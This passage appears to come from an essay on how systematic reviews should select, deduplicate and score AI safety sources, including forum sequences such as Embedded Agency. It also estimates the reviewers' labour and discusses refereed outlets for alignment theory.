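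Steinhardt then questioned the criterion itself, arguing that reviewers who judge what motivated a paper may end up relying on the reputation of the organisation behind it. His example was verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave within set limits. He expected that if a few researchers at MIRI worked on verification and academics ignored them, their papers would get into the database. Yet the database had left out an early academic paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, one of two that he credited with opening up the subject and leading many others to work on it.

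Riedel accepted that judging motivation could add to the bias. He said MIRI's researchers would probably mention transformative AI in their papers, which would help him see the connection, or might lead a non-expert like him to see one that wasn't there. To be consistent, he would leave out the hypothetical MIRI papers too. He liked the idea of including notable early work with a less direct link to safety, but he couldn't judge notability without expert help, and the database was a side project. He added the papers Steinhardt had named and expected to drop them at the next review.

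A rule that selects papers by their authors' motives favours authors whose motives are already known. But Riedel needed some way to limit the papers, because far more are relevant to AI safety than two people can read. On the Alignment Forum, the same rule would exclude almost nothing, because nearly everyone there is worried about advanced AI. A rule about content would treat academics and forum writers more equally. For example, a reviewer could require a definition, argument, result or open problem that bears on a named question, regardless of who wrote it or why.

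### How recent reviews mix their sources

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 AI risks from 74 documents. They searched Scopus and seven preprint servers with the same query. Each document had to propose a broad classification of AI risks, but it didn't have to be peer-reviewed. They excluded theses, book chapters and commentaries because pilot searches suggested that these would add a lot of screening and few relevant results. Cochrane requires this kind of justification for restrictions on format.

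The review includes 74 documents: 25 peer-reviewed articles, 8 conference papers, 26 preprints and 15 reports. A peer-review-only rule would therefore have kept at most 33 of them, or about 45 per cent.

Of the 74 documents, only 21 came from the database search. Another 13 came from following citations and 40 from recommendations, most of them made after the original search. Recommendations help reviewers find work that databases miss, but they depend on who knows about the project, much as Riedel's collection depended on who answered his emails. Slattery and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting suggestions from anyone through a public form and applying the same criteria to all of them. They accepted 31 of the 122 documents recommended since May 2024.

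Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) took a looser approach in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review of the use of AI in engineered systems for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering safety. They analysed 333 sources, including refereed papers, preprints, news reports, think-tank reports, newsletters and social media posts. They limited the literature search to 20 days because the evidence was changing quickly. Their methodology section gives no search terms and no rule for deciding whether a source is good enough. That may be acceptable in a review meant as a starting point for a larger study, but it makes the review hard for another team to repeat.

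The most explicit rules are in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of safety testing for language models. It counted 373 primary studies, including preprints, and tracked 24 grey literature records, such as companies' system cards, separately. It kept 11 of those records for context but did not include them in the 373.

Ulurmak and Kurban also judge sources claim by claim. They treat a company's system card as authoritative about which tests the company says it ran, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than a competitor's. This approach also works well for forum posts. Wentworth's early posts are strong evidence of what he believed at the time, but much weaker evidence that different minds learn the same abstractions.

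Keeping grey literature in a separate group works for a survey of experiments, where the main evidence is in papers. In a review of agent foundations, however, it would put some of the main works in the group that doesn't count.

### A protocol for one forum sequence

A reviewer surveying the problems alignment theorists work on could combine these rules and apply them to *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's forum sequence. The reviewer would publish a content rule like the one above before searching. The abstract of the arXiv version doesn't mention AI, so the reviewer would have to read the text to see that it qualifies.

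The reviewer then has to decide what counts as one work. Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* as six posts, a single post with the full text, and an arXiv version, which makes eight records. A simple rule is to count posts by the same authors as one work if the authors planned them as a series and published them within a few months. Under this rule, *Embedded Agency* is one work. The infra-Bayesianism posts appeared over several years and contain separate results, so the reviewer would count them as several. Other rules are defensible, but the reviewer should choose one before counting, because counting every post separately could make theory's share look several times larger.

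Next, the reviewer saves the version they read. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026) notes that web pages change and disappear, so its reviewers recorded the data they needed when they opened each page. In the small trial by Garousi and colleagues, the link to one of the five sources had broken. For a forum post, the reviewer can save a dated copy in a public web archive and keep another with the review's data. The copy should include the comments, since these may contain the only criticism of the post. For the arXiv version, recording the version number is enough.

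Duplicate checks can miss links between versions of the same work. Ulurmak and Kurban match by DOI, then by arXiv or OpenReview identifier, then by title, first author and year. The forum posts have neither kind of identifier, so they have to be matched by title, first author and year. The 2018 full-text post and the 2019 arXiv paper share a title, but a strict match on the year would miss the connection. A person should therefore check every forum work for a paper by the same authors over the following few years. The reviewer can then quote the most stable version and record both dates, to avoid treating a 2018 idea as new in 2019.

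Here is one reasonable way to score the sequence with the checklist from Garousi and colleagues:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 2–4 of 4 | The authors have expertise and other publications, but reviewers may disagree about whether MIRI is a reputable institution |
| Methodology | 4 of 6 | It has a clear aim, a specific question, references and stated limits, but no stated method or particular population |
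| Objectivity | 2 of 4 | It is balanced and mostly impersonal, but has no data, and MIRI raised money for this research |
| Date | 1 of 1 | Every version has a date |
| Related sources | 1 of 1 | The authors discuss earlier models of agents |
| Novelty | 2 of 2 | They bring scattered problems together and challenge a standard assumption |
| Impact | 1 of 1 | Other researchers often link to it |
| Outlet | 0 of 1 | It appeared on a forum |
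| Total | 13–15 of 20 | |

The sequence passes easily, but its score is little evidence of its quality. It loses points for having no data and no particular population, which a work about agents in general doesn't need. None of the questions covers whether the reasoning is valid, so a sequence with a fatal error in its central argument could get the same 13 to 15 points.

For theoretical work, a reviewer should replace the questions that don't apply with three others. Are the main terms precise enough for two readers to apply them the same way? Do the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions? Has anyone outside the author's circle checked the central argument or proof? If the reviewer can't answer the last two, it is better to enter "unknown" than to guess. The reviewer should ask the same questions of refereed papers, since referees may not have read the proofs.

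The reviewer then looks for published criticism in the comments, in posts that link to the work, and in papers that cite it. For each critique, the reviewer should record who made it, which claim it concerns and how the author responded. For *Embedded Agency*, the record would include Wyeth and Hutter's paper on AIXI. For Wentworth's work, it would include his concession of the point about low-dimensional summaries. If the reviewer finds no critiques, they should record where they looked.

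Finally, the reviewer reports each result under three rules: refereed works only, refereed works and preprints, and all works. For the AI Risk Repository, the totals would be 33, 59 and 74 documents. *Embedded Agency* is on arXiv, so it would appear in the second and third totals, while the original infra-Bayesianism sequence would appear only in the third. Readers need to argue about peer review only if a conclusion changes between rules, and they can then see which works changed it and read those first.

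### The cost in labour

The 2,138 Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues downloaded in 2022 give a rough idea of how much work this takes. If two people each spend a minute per post on a first screening, they need about 71 hours between them. If they keep a tenth of the posts and each spend an hour reading and scoring every one, that adds about 428 hours. The total is around 500 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for each person. The times per post are guesses, and an hour is far too short for checking a long proof.

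Software can shorten the screening. Slattery and colleagues used a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves likely papers to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 of 17,288 records and left the rest unread. But a fault caused the first model to rank one of four papers they already knew to be important several thousand places further down. A different model brought it up almost immediately. Before using such a program to exclude records, a team should test it on works they know they want, including some forum posts.

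Forum posts are slower to screen than papers because few have abstracts. The reviewers in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of grey literature on software, had the same problem and judged relevance from the title, author, search snippet and visible text. They worked in pairs, tried out their criteria on 10 sources first, and asked a third researcher to settle disagreements. The trial takes little effort, and it showed them where their criteria were unclear. A team could also save time by fully scoring only the posts that affect a conclusion and listing the others as unassessed.

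Reviewers still need judgement under these rules. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a post contains a result, whether a sequence is one work or five, and whether an author's reply answers a critique. But they record their decisions under this protocol, so a critic can change one and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Refereed outlets for alignment theory

Theorists could also get more of their work refereed, which would spare literature reviewers some of this labour. ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, has its own proceedings, and a separate journal for alignment research is planned. Outlets like these could find referees who know the subject and wouldn't ask a theorist for a token experiment. Arb Research's 2025 list has 28 theory titles, of which four are refereed. That number rises to seven if the list's three works by Demski and Eisenstat passed review at a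 conference of this kind and a literature reviewer accepts that as peer review.

A review that searches only Web of Science or Scopus will miss papers in specialist outlets that those databases don't index, even if the papers satisfy a peer-review-only rule. Web of Science has strict rules for proceedings, so a small venue may need years to get in, or may never try. Until these venues are indexed, reviewers should check their websites.

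The referees would also come from a small community, and many would know the authors and share their assumptions. Editors could reduce this problem by pairing an alignment researcher with an outside mathematician, philosopher or statistician, and by publishing the referees' reports. Readers learn more from seeing that a referee checked the proof of the main theorem but doubted its relevance to AI than from knowing only that the paper was accepted.

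New outlets do little for older work unless its authors submit it. *Embedded Agency* is eight years old, and its authors have little reason to send it to a journal now.
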